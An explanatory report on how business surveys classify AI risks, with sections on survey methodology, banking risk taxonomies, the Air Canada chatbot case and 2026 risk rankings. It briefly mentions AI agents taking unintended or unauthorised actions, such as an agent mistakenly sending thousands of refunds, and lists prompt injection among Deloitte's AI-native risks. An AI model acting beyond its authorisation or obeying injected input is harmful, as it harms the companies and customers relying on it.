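# The business risks of AI in consultancy surveys: how the risks are classified and what the evidence shows

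## Who surveys companies about AI risk, and how a survey is made

In a business survey of AI risk, a consulting, accounting, insurance or technology firm asks executives what could go wrong when their companies use artificial intelligence, what has already gone wrong, and what they are doing about it. AI risk here means the chance that a company's use of AI, or AI used against it, harms the company or others. For example, a chatbot might quote customers the wrong price, or a fraudster might clone a finance director's voice. McKinsey has run a yearly survey on companies' use of AI since 2017, and by 2026 most large advisory firms had at least one of their own. People who summarise the answers usually sort them into operational, reputational, legal and ethical risk.

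### The publishers and what they sell

Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey and BCG (Boston Consulting Group) advise senior managers on their company's direction. Both also help clients choose, build and install AI systems, and advise on the controls around them. The people who write up the surveys often run that AI business. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of McKinsey's survey, for example, and Tinkoff and Van der Veken are both global leaders of QuantumBlack, the firm's AI arm.

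Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and the smaller Grant Thornton are accounting networks that audit company accounts and sell tax and business advice. Their work on AI risk grows out of auditing. They examine a client's AI systems and the rules for using them, and help the client prepare for regulation. The firms usually call this "responsible AI", meaning the principles, controls and oversight that should keep AI use safe, fair and lawful. KPMG's *Responsible AI and the challenge of AI risk* (2023) presents a survey of 140 executives at large US companies and closes with a description of KPMG's own responsible AI service. KPMG also asked whether respondents would buy a diagnostic tool for finding risks in their AI models, a question close to market research, and 39% said they were very likely to. Jackson and McLain (2024) report on EY's AI risk and governance survey in *AI governance has entered its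 next phase*, a page that EY updated in September 2026. McLain leads AI work in EY's technology risk practice for the Americas. Grant Thornton asked nearly 1,000 US business leaders whether their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days, and 78% lacked full confidence that it could, according to the release on Business Wire.

Gallagher is one of the largest insurance brokers, which arrange cover between companies and insurers and advise clients on avoiding claims. A broker's clients may want to know whether their existing policies pay out when an AI system makes a costly mistake. Gartner is a research firm. Executives subscribe to its reports and its analysts' advice on many subjects, including the software that companies buy to keep track of their AI. IBM makes such software, as well as AI systems, and has a large consulting arm. All these publishers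 therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, which may influence their questions and results.

The firm that publishes a survey has often hired another company to conduct it. Oxford Economics, a British research and forecasting company, worked with EY on a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covered the results in December. Earlier that year, Oxford Economics had worked with the research institute of IBM, which competes with EY in the market for AI advice, on a survey of 2,000 technology executives in 33 geographies. IBM (2026) published it in June. The industry calls such work "thought leadership", meaning research that a company publishes to show that it knows a field. Oxford Economics' *Thought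 leadership development* lists services from research design to promoting the finished report, and includes a lead analyst at EY crediting the company's work with having "helped strengthen our voice in the AI market".

### One survey from commission to headline

A survey that IBM published in October 2026 was produced in the usual way. IBM commissioned it from Censuswide, a market research consultancy in London. Censuswide says on its website that it supports insights, communication, PR and marketing teams, which suggests that these teams tend to order such work.

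The client and contractor normally start by drafting the questionnaire together, a step that contractors describe differently. Oxford Economics says its process starts from hypotheses to test, not conclusions to prove. *The What, How, and Why of Research-Based Content*, a guide to surveys for publicity from the market research company Drive Research, advises clients to think about the headlines and stories they want before they write the questions. The two descriptions are compatible, since a firm can ask an honest question and still have chosen it over other honest questions because the answer would make news.

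Most questions come with a fixed list of answers, and the length and content of the list strongly affect the results. KPMG offered the executives it surveyed six risks: data integrity, statistical validity, model accuracy, transparency, fairness, and resilience. McKinsey's 2026 list has fifteen, including privacy, intellectual property infringement, and the organisation's reputation, none of which were on KPMG's list. An executive worried about a copyright lawsuit therefore could not select that risk in KPMG's survey.

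The contractor then needs respondents. Censuswide uses an opt-in panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Members usually get a reward for answering, and they are not a random sample of any population. Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods* explains how YouGov, a large panel company, chooses respondents from its panel. YouGov records each member's age, sex, region and other details at recruitment, selects a group whose make-up matches the population under study, and invites only that group to take the survey. For a survey of executives, the relevant details are job title, industry and company size.

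McKinsey has built its own survey panel, which it says has more than 33,000 members. Savanta, a research company, recruits them. According to the privacy notice that McKinsey (2026) issued in July, new members' answers to a first questionnaire are used to decide which later surveys may suit them. McKinsey tells applicants that they will receive at most two survey invitations a month, and that the surveys are in English and typically take no more than 20 minutes each. Members do not have to name their employer. In return for taking part, they see the results early, are invited to webcasts and can join a private LinkedIn group. A group of 552 members completed the AI survey in both 2025 and 2026. Other firms write to their own clients and contacts instead, which is cheaper but limits the survey to companies that already deal with the firm.

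Fieldwork, the period in which people can answer, is short. Censuswide collected IBM's 3,221 responses between 14 and 24 September from executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In its methodology note, Censuswide (2025) says that during fieldwork it removes respondents who answer implausibly fast or whose answers clash with their profile, and compares the technical "fingerprints" of their computers to catch people who answer twice. These checks can catch careless or fake respondents, but not a real executive who is mistaken about what happened in another department.

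Contractors often set the number of respondents from each country in advance. IBM's *Two-thirds of surveyed enterprises in EMEA report significant productivity gains from AI* reports a September 2025 survey in which Censuswide took 500 respondents from each of several markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), including the UK and Germany. Equal quotas give every country the same weight in the overall results, whatever its size, unless someone adjusts the figures afterwards.

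That adjustment is weighting: some people's answers count for more than one and others' for less. McKinsey weights its data by each country's share of world GDP, in order to correct for differences in response rates. An invented case shows the effect. Suppose 200 people answer in country A and 100 in country B, and 60% of the first group and 30% of the second tick "inaccuracy" as a risk. Without weights, 150 of 300 people have ticked it, or 50%. Now suppose country B's economy is three times the size of A's, so that A should count for a quarter of the result and B for three quarters. The weighted share is

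0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30% = 37.5%.

The weighting lowers the published figure by an eighth of the whole scale, although nobody has changed an answer. This corrects the balance between countries, but if the respondents in country B were unusually relaxed about AI, it also gives their answers more influence.

The firm then publishes the report with a note on method. These notes vary considerably in how much they disclose, even within one firm. For a survey of 500 leaders in the US technology industry, EY (2026) named the contractor, Atomik Research, along with the dates, the job titles and the minimum company size. For the fifth wave of its AI Pulse Survey, with 534 senior leaders, EY (2026) credited only "a third-party vendor". Both notes give a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points. The standard formula for a question that splits respondents evenly is 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*), where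 *n* is the number of respondents. With 500 people, it gives about 4.4 points. The formula measures only the chance error in a random sample, not whether the sample was drawn from the right group of people.

Most readers see the press release. IBM published its release on 14 October, twenty days after fieldwork closed, together with a longer report. The title, IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), differs slightly from the data, because the survey counted executives, several of whom could in principle work for the same enterprise. Eight in ten executives told Censuswide that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of those, 40% reported a change in AI governance policy in response, which is roughly 32% of all respondents. Guidance for journalists from Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) lists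 press releases that alter the wording of a question among its warning signs.

News sites then report on the release, with or without caveats. In this case, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) gave a careful account four days later. It pointed out that the 80% is not the share of businesses that suffered a data breach, because IBM also counted failures of AI agents and wrong decisions by AI systems as incidents. An unchanged policy also doesn't prove that a company did nothing, since it may have retrained staff or fixed the software.

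### Worry, mitigation, events and money lost

Headlines about "AI risk" draw on answers to four sorts of survey question. The first is about worry, or perceived risk: what respondents fear or think important, whether or not it has ever happened. The second is about mitigation, the action a company takes to make a risk less likely or less harmful. The third is about events, or AI incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though the threshold for what counts varies by survey. The fourth, which a few firms ask, is about how much the incidents cost. The example questions below are invented.

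| Subject | Invented question | What a result of 60% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Which three of these AI risks concern you most? | 60% of respondents put the risk in their top three |
| Mitigation | Which of these AI risks is your company working to reduce? | 60% report some action, however slight |
| Events | In the past 12 months, has an AI system at your company given a customer wrong information? | 60% know of at least one case |
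| Money lost | How much did AI-related problems cost your company in the past 12 months? | 60% name a sum above some line, such as $1 million |

KPMG asked about worry and mitigation separately, and data integrity, statistical validity and model accuracy were the top three risks both times. McKinsey's fifteen-item question in 2026 covers only mitigation. IBM's eight-in-ten figure is about events, but only those that someone noticed and reported to the board. A company with good internal reporting will therefore say yes more often than one where problems go unreported. The best-known figures on financial losses come from EY (2025), which surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries. It found that 99% reported losses from AI-related risks, and 64% put them above $1 million.

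The four can easily diverge within a single company. For example, a bank where staff check every chatbot reply before it goes out could have plenty of mitigation, no events, and managers who no longer worry about the chatbot. A shop where nobody reads the chatbot's replies may also report no events.

### Risk as likelihood and severity

Specialists use the word "risk" more strictly than the surveys do. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a composite of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The definition in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is nearly the same: the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

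The simplest way to combine a risk's probability and cost is to multiply them, which gives an expected yearly loss. For example, a company might have a 90% chance of its chatbot misinforming customers this year, at a cost of $20,000, and a 2% chance of an AI tool leaking its customer records, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $18,000 from the chatbot and $100,000 from the leak, which puts the leak well ahead. Multiplying is a crude method, because a small firm that could withstand losing $100,000 every year might not survive losing $5 million once.

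If a survey asked a thousand such companies which of the two risks concerned them more, perhaps 700 would choose the chatbot, because they see it go wrong every week. The resulting 70% is the share of respondents who gave that answer, not a probability or a sum of money. If all thousand executives ticked a leak on a list of concerns, the survey figure for leaks would be 100%, even if they all believed that a leak had only a 2% chance of happening.

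Questions about events come closer to measuring likelihood. If a fifth of a representative group of companies had a leak last year, then one in five is a fair first guess at the yearly chance for a company of that type. But the guess depends heavily on how serious an event must be to count. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Very few of the decision errors that can count towards IBM's 80% are likely to meet that definition. Questions about money come closer to measuring severity, although an average doesn't show how the losses are spread. EY estimated an average loss of $4.4 million for companies that had experienced such risks. Ten companies have that average if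 each loses $4.4 million, but also if nine lose $1.1 million and the tenth loses $34.1 million.

Companies themselves may not know either number. NIST gives several reasons why AI risk is hard to measure: much of the software comes from outside suppliers who may not disclose how they tested it, experts have not agreed on reliable metrics, and a system can behave differently in use than it did in the laboratory. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

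## How AI risks are sorted into operational, reputational, legal and ethical

Firms use the four headings loosely, but the following definitions fit most of the uses.

Operational risk is the chance of loss from failures in a company's processes, people or systems, or from outside events that disrupt its work. For example, a retailer's forecasting model may lead it to order far too much stock after shoppers change their habits. A supplier's AI service may go down for a day, leaving a call centre unable to answer its customers.

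Legal risk is the chance that a court, a regulator or an opponent in a dispute makes the company pay money or stop doing something. A marketing team might publish an AI-generated picture that closely copies a photographer's work and face a copyright claim. A clinic might paste patient records into an outside supplier's chatbot, in breach of data protection law.

Reputational risk is the chance that customers, staff, investors or the public think worse of the company and act on it. A customer may post a screenshot of a rude reply from a shop's chatbot, or a fake video may show the chief executive announcing a product recall. The company can lose sales because of the fake video even though it has done nothing wrong.

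Ethical risk is the chance that a company's use of AI wrongs somebody, whether or not the law forbids it. Recruitment software may rank applicants lower because they took time off to care for a relative. A companion app may keep lonely users paying by making them feel guilty when they try to leave.

People disagree most about the ethical category because it needs a standard of right and wrong. McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede (2024), in *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications*, define ethical risks as the unexpected bad consequences of actions that conflict with an organisation's own norms or code of ethics. Taken literally, this means the companion app poses less ethical risk to a company whose code of ethics doesn't cover manipulation. McGrath and colleagues partly avoid this problem by deriving a company's principles from five general ones: autonomy, doing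 good, avoiding harm, justice, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can understand an AI system and hold someone responsible for it.

### Origins in enterprise risk management

The categories come from enterprise risk management, in which a company applies one procedure to all its risks. Staff identify the risks, rate the likelihood and impact of each, and decide whether to avoid it, pass it to someone else (such as an insurer), reduce it or accept it. The categories vary by company. According to McGrath and colleagues, they are generally financial, operational, strategic and compliance risk, and some companies add reputational risk.

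The three researchers want companies that build or use AI to cover ethical risks in their risk systems as well. They surveyed 206 people responsible for AI at US organisations with 100 or more employees, and concluded that existing risk systems concentrate on economic risks and neglect ethical ones. The respondents came from an online panel, and large organisations were overrepresented.

The four AI headings keep operational risk from the older list, widen compliance into legal risk, add reputational and ethical risk, and drop financial and strategic risk. Dropping financial risk does little harm, since any of the other risks can cost money, but dropping strategic risk leaves some failures without a heading. A company can spend heavily on AI and get little back, or adopt it too late and lose customers to a faster rival, without any system failure, lawsuit, scandal or moral wrong. *Are Companies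 Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a 2025 analysis of US annual reports, has a separate category for competitive risk.

### The banking definition

Bank regulation defines operational risk more strictly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, including how much capital they must hold in case of losses. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023), where RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition expressly includes legal risk, such as fines, penalties and private settlements, and excludes strategic and reputational risk.

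Suppose a bank's chatbot misdescribes a savings account, the regulator fines the bank, and some customers leave after reading about it. Under the Basel definition, the fine is an operational loss but the loss of customers is not. This is probably because a fine appears in the accounts with a date and an amount, whereas nobody can say exactly how many customers left because of a news story. A summary that lists "operational" and "legal" separately therefore splits what bank regulators treat as one category, and the two headings overlap unless the firm redefines them.

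Banks have found the Basel scheme too coarse for daily use. In 2018 ORX, an association of financial institutions that share information about operational risk, surveyed 44 of the largest financial companies. ORX's *Developing an industry risk taxonomy* reports that 90% already used more than the Basel Committee's seven event types. Their additions included data management, outside suppliers and "model risk", the risk that a company relies on a faulty mathematical model. In *An emergent taxonomy for operational risk*, Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues describe the resulting list, which has 16 risks at the top level and 61 below. They built it from the lists of 58 institutions and checked it against two more, but found it difficult to write categories that covered everything without overlapping.

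ORX also separates causes, events and impacts. The causes it lists are people, processes, technology and external events, much as in the Basel definition. The impacts include lost money, trouble with regulators, harm to customers and damage to reputation. ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) calls this a "bow tie", because several causes can lead to one event, the knot, and several impacts can follow from it. The taxonomy sorts impacts both by how they reach the organisation, for example through a damaged reputation, and by who suffers them.

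Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* takes a selection of the top-level risks on the ORX list and describes how AI could make each one worse or help manage it. For instance, uncontrolled automation can produce large numbers of errors that nobody notices, but a trained model can block fraudulent payments. AI may reinforce bias in credit decisions, while other software can test those decisions for bias. Banks that depend on a supplier's AI often can't see how it works, though they can use AI to find risky terms in the supplier's contract.

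Deloitte found that many AI incidents fit several ORX headings at once. Some could count as conduct risk (roughly, treating customers badly), model risk or data management, depending on what went wrong first. It also lists five "AI native" risks that it believes fit no heading:

- hallucination, in which a system produces plausible but false statements
- actions that nobody programmed or intended
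- prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that manipulates the system
- users' tendency to credit AI with human qualities
- overreliance on AI, which can weaken people's own judgement

The case for new headings is weaker than the list suggests. Elsewhere in the same report, Deloitte treats hallucination as a new kind of model behaviour and prompt injection as a new way to attack a system, and both descriptions fit existing headings quite well. Most banks have kept their old categories and fitted AI into them. ORX has made this easier with an "AI/ML" flag that a bank can attach to an incident under any heading. The bank can then count its AI incidents without moving them to a new heading or counting any twice.

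### Which surveys use the four headings

Most of the well-known surveys list risks without grouping them. McKinsey lists its fifteen without headings, and KPMG did the same with its six.

The insurer Allianz (2026) comes closest to the four-way scheme in its yearly survey of business risks, which sorts AI risk into operational, legal and compliance, and reputational. Operational risk covers business interruptions, system failures and errors that spread through automated work. Legal and compliance risk covers breaches of new regulations and liability for harmful results. Allianz has no ethical category and puts unethical use of AI and biased decisions under reputational risk, as sources of "brand damage". Read strictly, this means that a biased hiring tool creates no reputational risk until someone discovers the bias.

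Gallagher published a ranked list of eleven items in February 2026. The second is "Legal and reputational risks", so the result doesn't show how many executives feared lawsuits and how many feared bad publicity. In a comment on the same page, the managing director of Gallagher's cyber business names legal, operational and reputational exposures separately. The list also has one item for "Ethical risk and weak governance" and another for algorithmic bias and discrimination, which most people would call an ethical risk. Anyone who wants a figure for ethical risk must decide whether to use one item or both, and can't add the two figures because the same person may have chosen both items.

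*The 3 Categories of AI Risk*, from NC State's ERM Initiative, sorts the risks differently. It draws on a global survey of executives that the university centre conducted with the consulting firm Protiviti. Its categories are cybersecurity and data integrity, integration with existing operations, and whether staff have the right skills. All three would fall mainly under operational risk in the four-way scheme.

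### McKinsey's fifteen items under the four headings

The list Tinkoff and colleagues published in August 2026 is a good test of the scheme because it is long and has no headings. The table puts each item under the closest category, but several placements are debatable.

| McKinsey's item | Closest category | Also touches |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Operational | Legal, reputational |
| Cybersecurity (AI-driven social engineering) | Operational | Legal, reputational |
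| Cybersecurity (AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities) | Operational | Legal, reputational |
| Physical safety | Operational | Legal, ethical |
| Unauthorized or unintended action | Operational (poor fit) | Legal, ethical |
| Explainability | Operational (poor fit) | Legal, ethical |
| Personal/individual privacy | Legal | Ethical, reputational |
| Regulatory compliance | Legal | Operational |
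| Intellectual property infringement | Legal | Ethical |
| Organizational reputation | Reputational | Can follow from any of the others |
| Equity and fairness | Ethical | Legal, reputational |
| Environmental impact | Ethical | Legal, reputational |
| Workforce/labor displacement | Ethical (poor fit) | Operational, reputational |
| Political stability | Ethical (poor fit) | Operational |
| National security | Ethical (poor fit) | Legal, operational |

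Six items are classed as operational risks, five as ethical, three as legal and one as reputational. An executive who ticked every box would report six operational risks and one reputational risk. If a summary adds up the ticks in each category and concludes that companies pay most attention to operational risk, much of that result may be due to the category having the most items.

Explainability is hard to classify because a lack of it harms nobody directly. A warehouse can safely use a model that nobody understands to predict how many parcels will arrive on Monday. The problem appears once something else has gone wrong. Engineers can't find the fault, a lender can't give a rejected applicant the reasons that the law may require, and the applicant has no reasons to dispute. Explainability could reasonably be listed as an operational, legal or ethical risk.

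Job displacement is hard to classify for another reason, which is that the company may intend it. A firm that installs AI to employ fewer people may record the job losses as a saving, while the harm falls on the people who lose their jobs. Gallagher's list has a similar item, "Job insecurity and industrial action", but including industrial action makes it a risk to the employer. A manager who expects redundancies but no strikes might well tick McKinsey's item and leave Gallagher's blank.

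The item "Unauthorized or unintended action" combines two problems. An AI agent with permission to issue refunds might send out ten thousand by mistake, which is unintended but authorised. An employee might deliberately use an agent to open colleagues' salary files, which is unauthorised but intended. The company would need tighter limits on the agent in the first case and better control over staff access in the second. A reader can learn from the item that a company is worried about what its AI systems do, but hardly anything about why.

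The labels "political stability" and "national security" are unclear because they don't specify who is harming whom. A company might fear that its AI products will help spread propaganda, which is an ethical risk, or that unrest will close its offices, which is an operational one.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A small Canadian case shows how one event can belong to all four categories. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the reduction within a week of asking the chatbot, and did not get it. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution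 Tribunal, which hears small claims, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the evidence and the decision.

Air Canada's website gave two different answers to the same question, which was an operational failure. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada's legal liability was for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site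 against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The reputational damage is harder to establish, and the decision contains no estimate of lost bookings. But it does publicly record that a large airline fought a bereaved customer over a few hundred dollars and tried to deny responsibility for its own chatbot, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". A company would probably pay much more than $812 to avoid such publicity.

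People could disagree about whether Air Canada also committed an ethical wrong. It misled a grieving person and then refused to honour what its chatbot had promised. In its defence, nothing in the decision suggests that it meant to deceive anyone, and it says it offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill. The case may not involve AI at all, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have been a simple program with prepared answers.

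### Causes, consequences and double counting

The Air Canada case falls under every heading because the headings describe different aspects of an event. "Operational" mostly refers to a cause, such as a failure in the company's processes, people or systems. "Reputational" refers to a consequence, so ORX lists it among impacts. "Legal" can refer to breaking a rule or to the resulting fine or order to pay damages. "Ethical" is a judgement about the event, and people may disagree about whether it was an accident or a wrong.

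Because one failure can fall into several categories, adding up their shares can count it more than once. In an invented survey, 100 companies each had one AI failure last year. Forty had a failure like Air Canada's and ticked all four categories. The other 60 had a short system outage and ticked only "operational". The survey would report operational risk at 100% and each of the other three at 40%. Adding up the legal, reputational and ethical shares would give 120%, although only 40 companies had a failure of that kind.

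The bow tie avoids the problem because a bank can record an event once and list its causes and consequences separately. Deloitte gives the example of a machine-learning system that misclassifies transactions in a bank's regulatory reports, which leads to financial penalties and a damaged reputation. In a bow tie, this is one event with two impacts, but a survey with a tick-box for each category could record it as three risks.

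### The MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to merge existing lists and classifications of AI risk into one scheme. They could not, because some lists described broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others described specific hazards, such as poor training data. They therefore built two schemes, one for causes and one for hazards, and classified risks by both. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps updating the database, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

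The causal scheme asks whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system went into use. The domain scheme sorts risks by subject, under seven headings:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

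These seven domains are divided into 24 subdomains. In the 2025 version of the database, AI systems were the cause of 41% of the risks and humans were the cause of 39%, while the rest had another cause or an unclear one. These percentages are shares of the risks that authors have written about, and they don't measure how often the risks occur.

The Air Canada chatbot is easier to classify in the repository. An AI system caused the harm unintentionally after it went into use, and the harm involved false or misleading information. Two of McKinsey's hard-to-classify items also fit, since the repository has one subdomain for lack of transparency and another for rising inequality and worse jobs. The causal questions would separate an employee's deliberate misuse of an agent from an agent's own mistake.

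Some of the scheme's subdomains still overlap. A chatbot's false answer, for example, could also count as a lack of capability or robustness, which is a separate subdomain. None of the 24 subdomains covers damage to a company's reputation or the cost of a lawsuit. The repository describes what AI may do to people and society, so a finance director would have to work out separately what AI could cost the company.

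### Harm to outsiders

Three of the four business headings, operational, reputational and legal, count a harm mainly when it reaches the company, as a breakdown, a loss of trust or a legal bill. Harm to other people counts under these headings only if it also hurts the company. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt because he had kept a screenshot and was willing to spend months pursuing the claim. A passenger who got the same wrong answer and gave up would have cost the airline nothing.

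Accountants call this a question of materiality, meaning which facts are important enough for a company to disclose. Under financial materiality, a company reports the risks that matter to its investors. Under impact materiality, it also reports risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks will never cost it anything. Supporters of financial materiality argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money anyway, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

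Allmendinger and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that harm always comes back to the company that caused it. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no such risk in its annual reports before or after. Under the four headings, the episode could appear only as an ethical risk, unless the outlets sued or the public took their side. Across the incidents in the study, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes or to the supply of reliable information. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged the risk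 of AI concentrating power in few hands. Both studies looked only at what companies publish, so executives may worry about such harms in private.

Only the ethical heading can include harm to outsiders, yet firms merge or omit it more often than the other three. Allianz treats ethics as part of reputation, and so does *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports. McKinsey's list covers harm to outsiders better than the four headings do, because it includes environmental impact, political stability and job displacement, which can all involve such harm.

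### The case for the four categories

The best argument for the scheme is that it shows a company who should act. Engineers and operations managers repair a faulty system, lawyers deal with claims and regulators, and the communications team answers the press. Ethical questions may go to a committee, the personnel department or the board. A more logical classification would be of little use if nobody were responsible for its categories. ORX makes a similar point about banks, where risk categories are expensive to change because they are built into reporting tools, committees and sometimes the structure of the organisation. Most of the banks it studied had chosen practical categories over theoretically pure ones.

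The four categories match company departments only roughly. Nearly half of the respondents in Gallagher's survey said the IT department was responsible for AI-related risks. Senior executives and risk managers came next, followed by the departments that use AI, which had overtaken both the legal and compliance team and the personnel department since the previous survey. If IT is responsible for most AI risk in practice, the four categories may suggest a division of labour that many companies don't have.

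Overlap between the categories does no harm when a company uses them to assign work. After its chatbot's mistake, Air Canada needed someone to correct the chatbot, someone to answer the claim and someone to decide whether to refund the bereaved customer. Each of them could reasonably have listed the mistake as a risk in their own area.

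## What executives say worries them, and what they act on

Errors or security ranked as the top AI risk in each of five large surveys published in 2026. However, the firms asked different people different questions, and each wrote its own list of possible answers.

### Five rankings

For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which is separate from its yearly survey on AI use, McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Inaccuracy ranked first, with 74% calling it a highly relevant risk, followed by cybersecurity at 72%. Only about 8% of the organisations reported an AI incident, so most of the respondents who chose inaccuracy worked for organisations that had reported none.

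The full results are in *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. The institute conducts the survey with McKinsey. Regulatory compliance came third with 63%, ahead of privacy (54%) and intellectual property infringement (51%). Physical safety (7%) and political stability (4%) came last. The survey had no respondents from China.

Gallagher's third yearly survey of AI adoption and risk (2026) covered more than 1,200 businesses worldwide and, for the first time, a group of insurance professionals. The businesses' top three risks were almost level: AI errors, misinformation and hallucinations (57%), legal and reputational risks (56%), and privacy violations and data breaches (55%). At least half also expected job insecurity and strikes, which ranked sixth, and falling engagement and fatigue with change, which ranked eighth, so the top eight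 risks are within about seven percentage points of each other. Even a random sample of 1,200 has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the order of the top three means very little. Gallagher describes errors, misuse and privacy breaches as "the most likely sources of risk", although the ranking doesn't measure likelihood.

For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people, from directors up to top executives, in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All their organisations had at least one AI system in daily use. Deloitte asked which AI risks their organisation was most concerned about. Of the 3,199 who answered, 73% chose data privacy and security. Legal, intellectual property and regulatory compliance followed with 50%, then governance and oversight (46%), model quality, consistency and explainability (46%), and workforce impact (30%). The shares add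 up to 245%, so the average respondent chose about two and a half of the five risks.

Deloitte concludes that the risks companies worry about most "all relate to governance". This conclusion was hard to avoid because governance was one of the survey's options, and Deloitte also counts privacy, legal compliance and model quality as governance matters.

For its cybersecurity survey, *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), PwC's research centre questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders from 71 countries between May and July 2026. It asked the security leaders among them which cyber threats their organisations were least prepared to address. Half named attacks on AI systems, ahead of threats to cloud computing (40%), breaches at outside suppliers (34%) and ransomware (33%). The question was about readiness, and a company may feel well prepared for the threat it fears most. It also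 covered only cyber threats, so the results can't show whether leaders worry more about security than about AI errors or lawsuits.

Gartner's quarterly list has the widest scope, because it covers every kind of emerging risk to a business. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*, gives the top five for the third quarter of 2026, based on responses from 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives:

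1. AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, in which attackers use AI to find software flaws faster than security teams can fix them
2. geopolitical shocks to energy supply
3. AI strategy miscalculation, or making big decisions on the strength of AI benefits that come late or fall short
4. AI-driven competitive displacement, or losing customers to rivals that use AI better
5. the AI workforce preparedness gap, which opens when jobs change faster than staff can learn

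The third and fourth risks were new to the list, as Gartner (2026) announced in November. Gartner ranks risks by a composite score, so its list has no percentages to compare with the other firms' figures.

The table sorts the main AI items under the four categories and adds a fifth row for strategic risks, which fall outside them. The percentages are best compared within a column because the questions differ between columns.

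| Category | McKinsey trust survey: relevant risks | Gallagher: perceived risks | Deloitte: most concerning risks | PwC: least prepared for | Gartner: emerging risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Inaccuracy 74%, cybersecurity 72%, unintended actions 44% | AI errors 57%, cyberattacks and fraud (4th), overreliance (5th) | Privacy and security 73% (also legal), model quality 46%, oversight 46% | Attacks on AI systems 50% | AI discovery of vulnerabilities (1st), workforce preparedness (5th) |
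| Legal | Compliance 63%, privacy 54%, intellectual property 51% | Legal and reputational risks 56%, privacy and data breaches 55% | Legal, intellectual property and compliance 50% | – | – |
| Reputational | Reputation 37% | In the same item as legal | – | – | – |
| Ethical | Fairness 30%, job displacement 16% | Ethical risk and weak governance (7th), bias (9th) | Workforce impact 30% | – | – |
| Strategic | – | Shareholder action over poor returns (10th) | – | – | Strategy miscalculation (3rd), competitive displacement (4th) |

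### Results that recur

Security ranked near the top in every survey that let respondents choose between it and other kinds of risk. It came second in McKinsey's trust survey and first, together with privacy, in Deloitte's. Data breaches and cyberattacks came third and fourth in Gallagher's ranking. AI-assisted hacking came first in Gartner's survey, where respondents could name any business risk.

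Errors ranked first in both surveys that listed them as a separate item. Deloitte's closest option was model quality, consistency and explainability, and an executive worried about a chatbot's false answers may not have recognised that as the same problem.

Bias and unfairness rank low. Fairness was ninth of fifteen items in McKinsey's trust survey, and algorithmic bias was ninth of eleven in Gallagher's. Deloitte's five options didn't include either.

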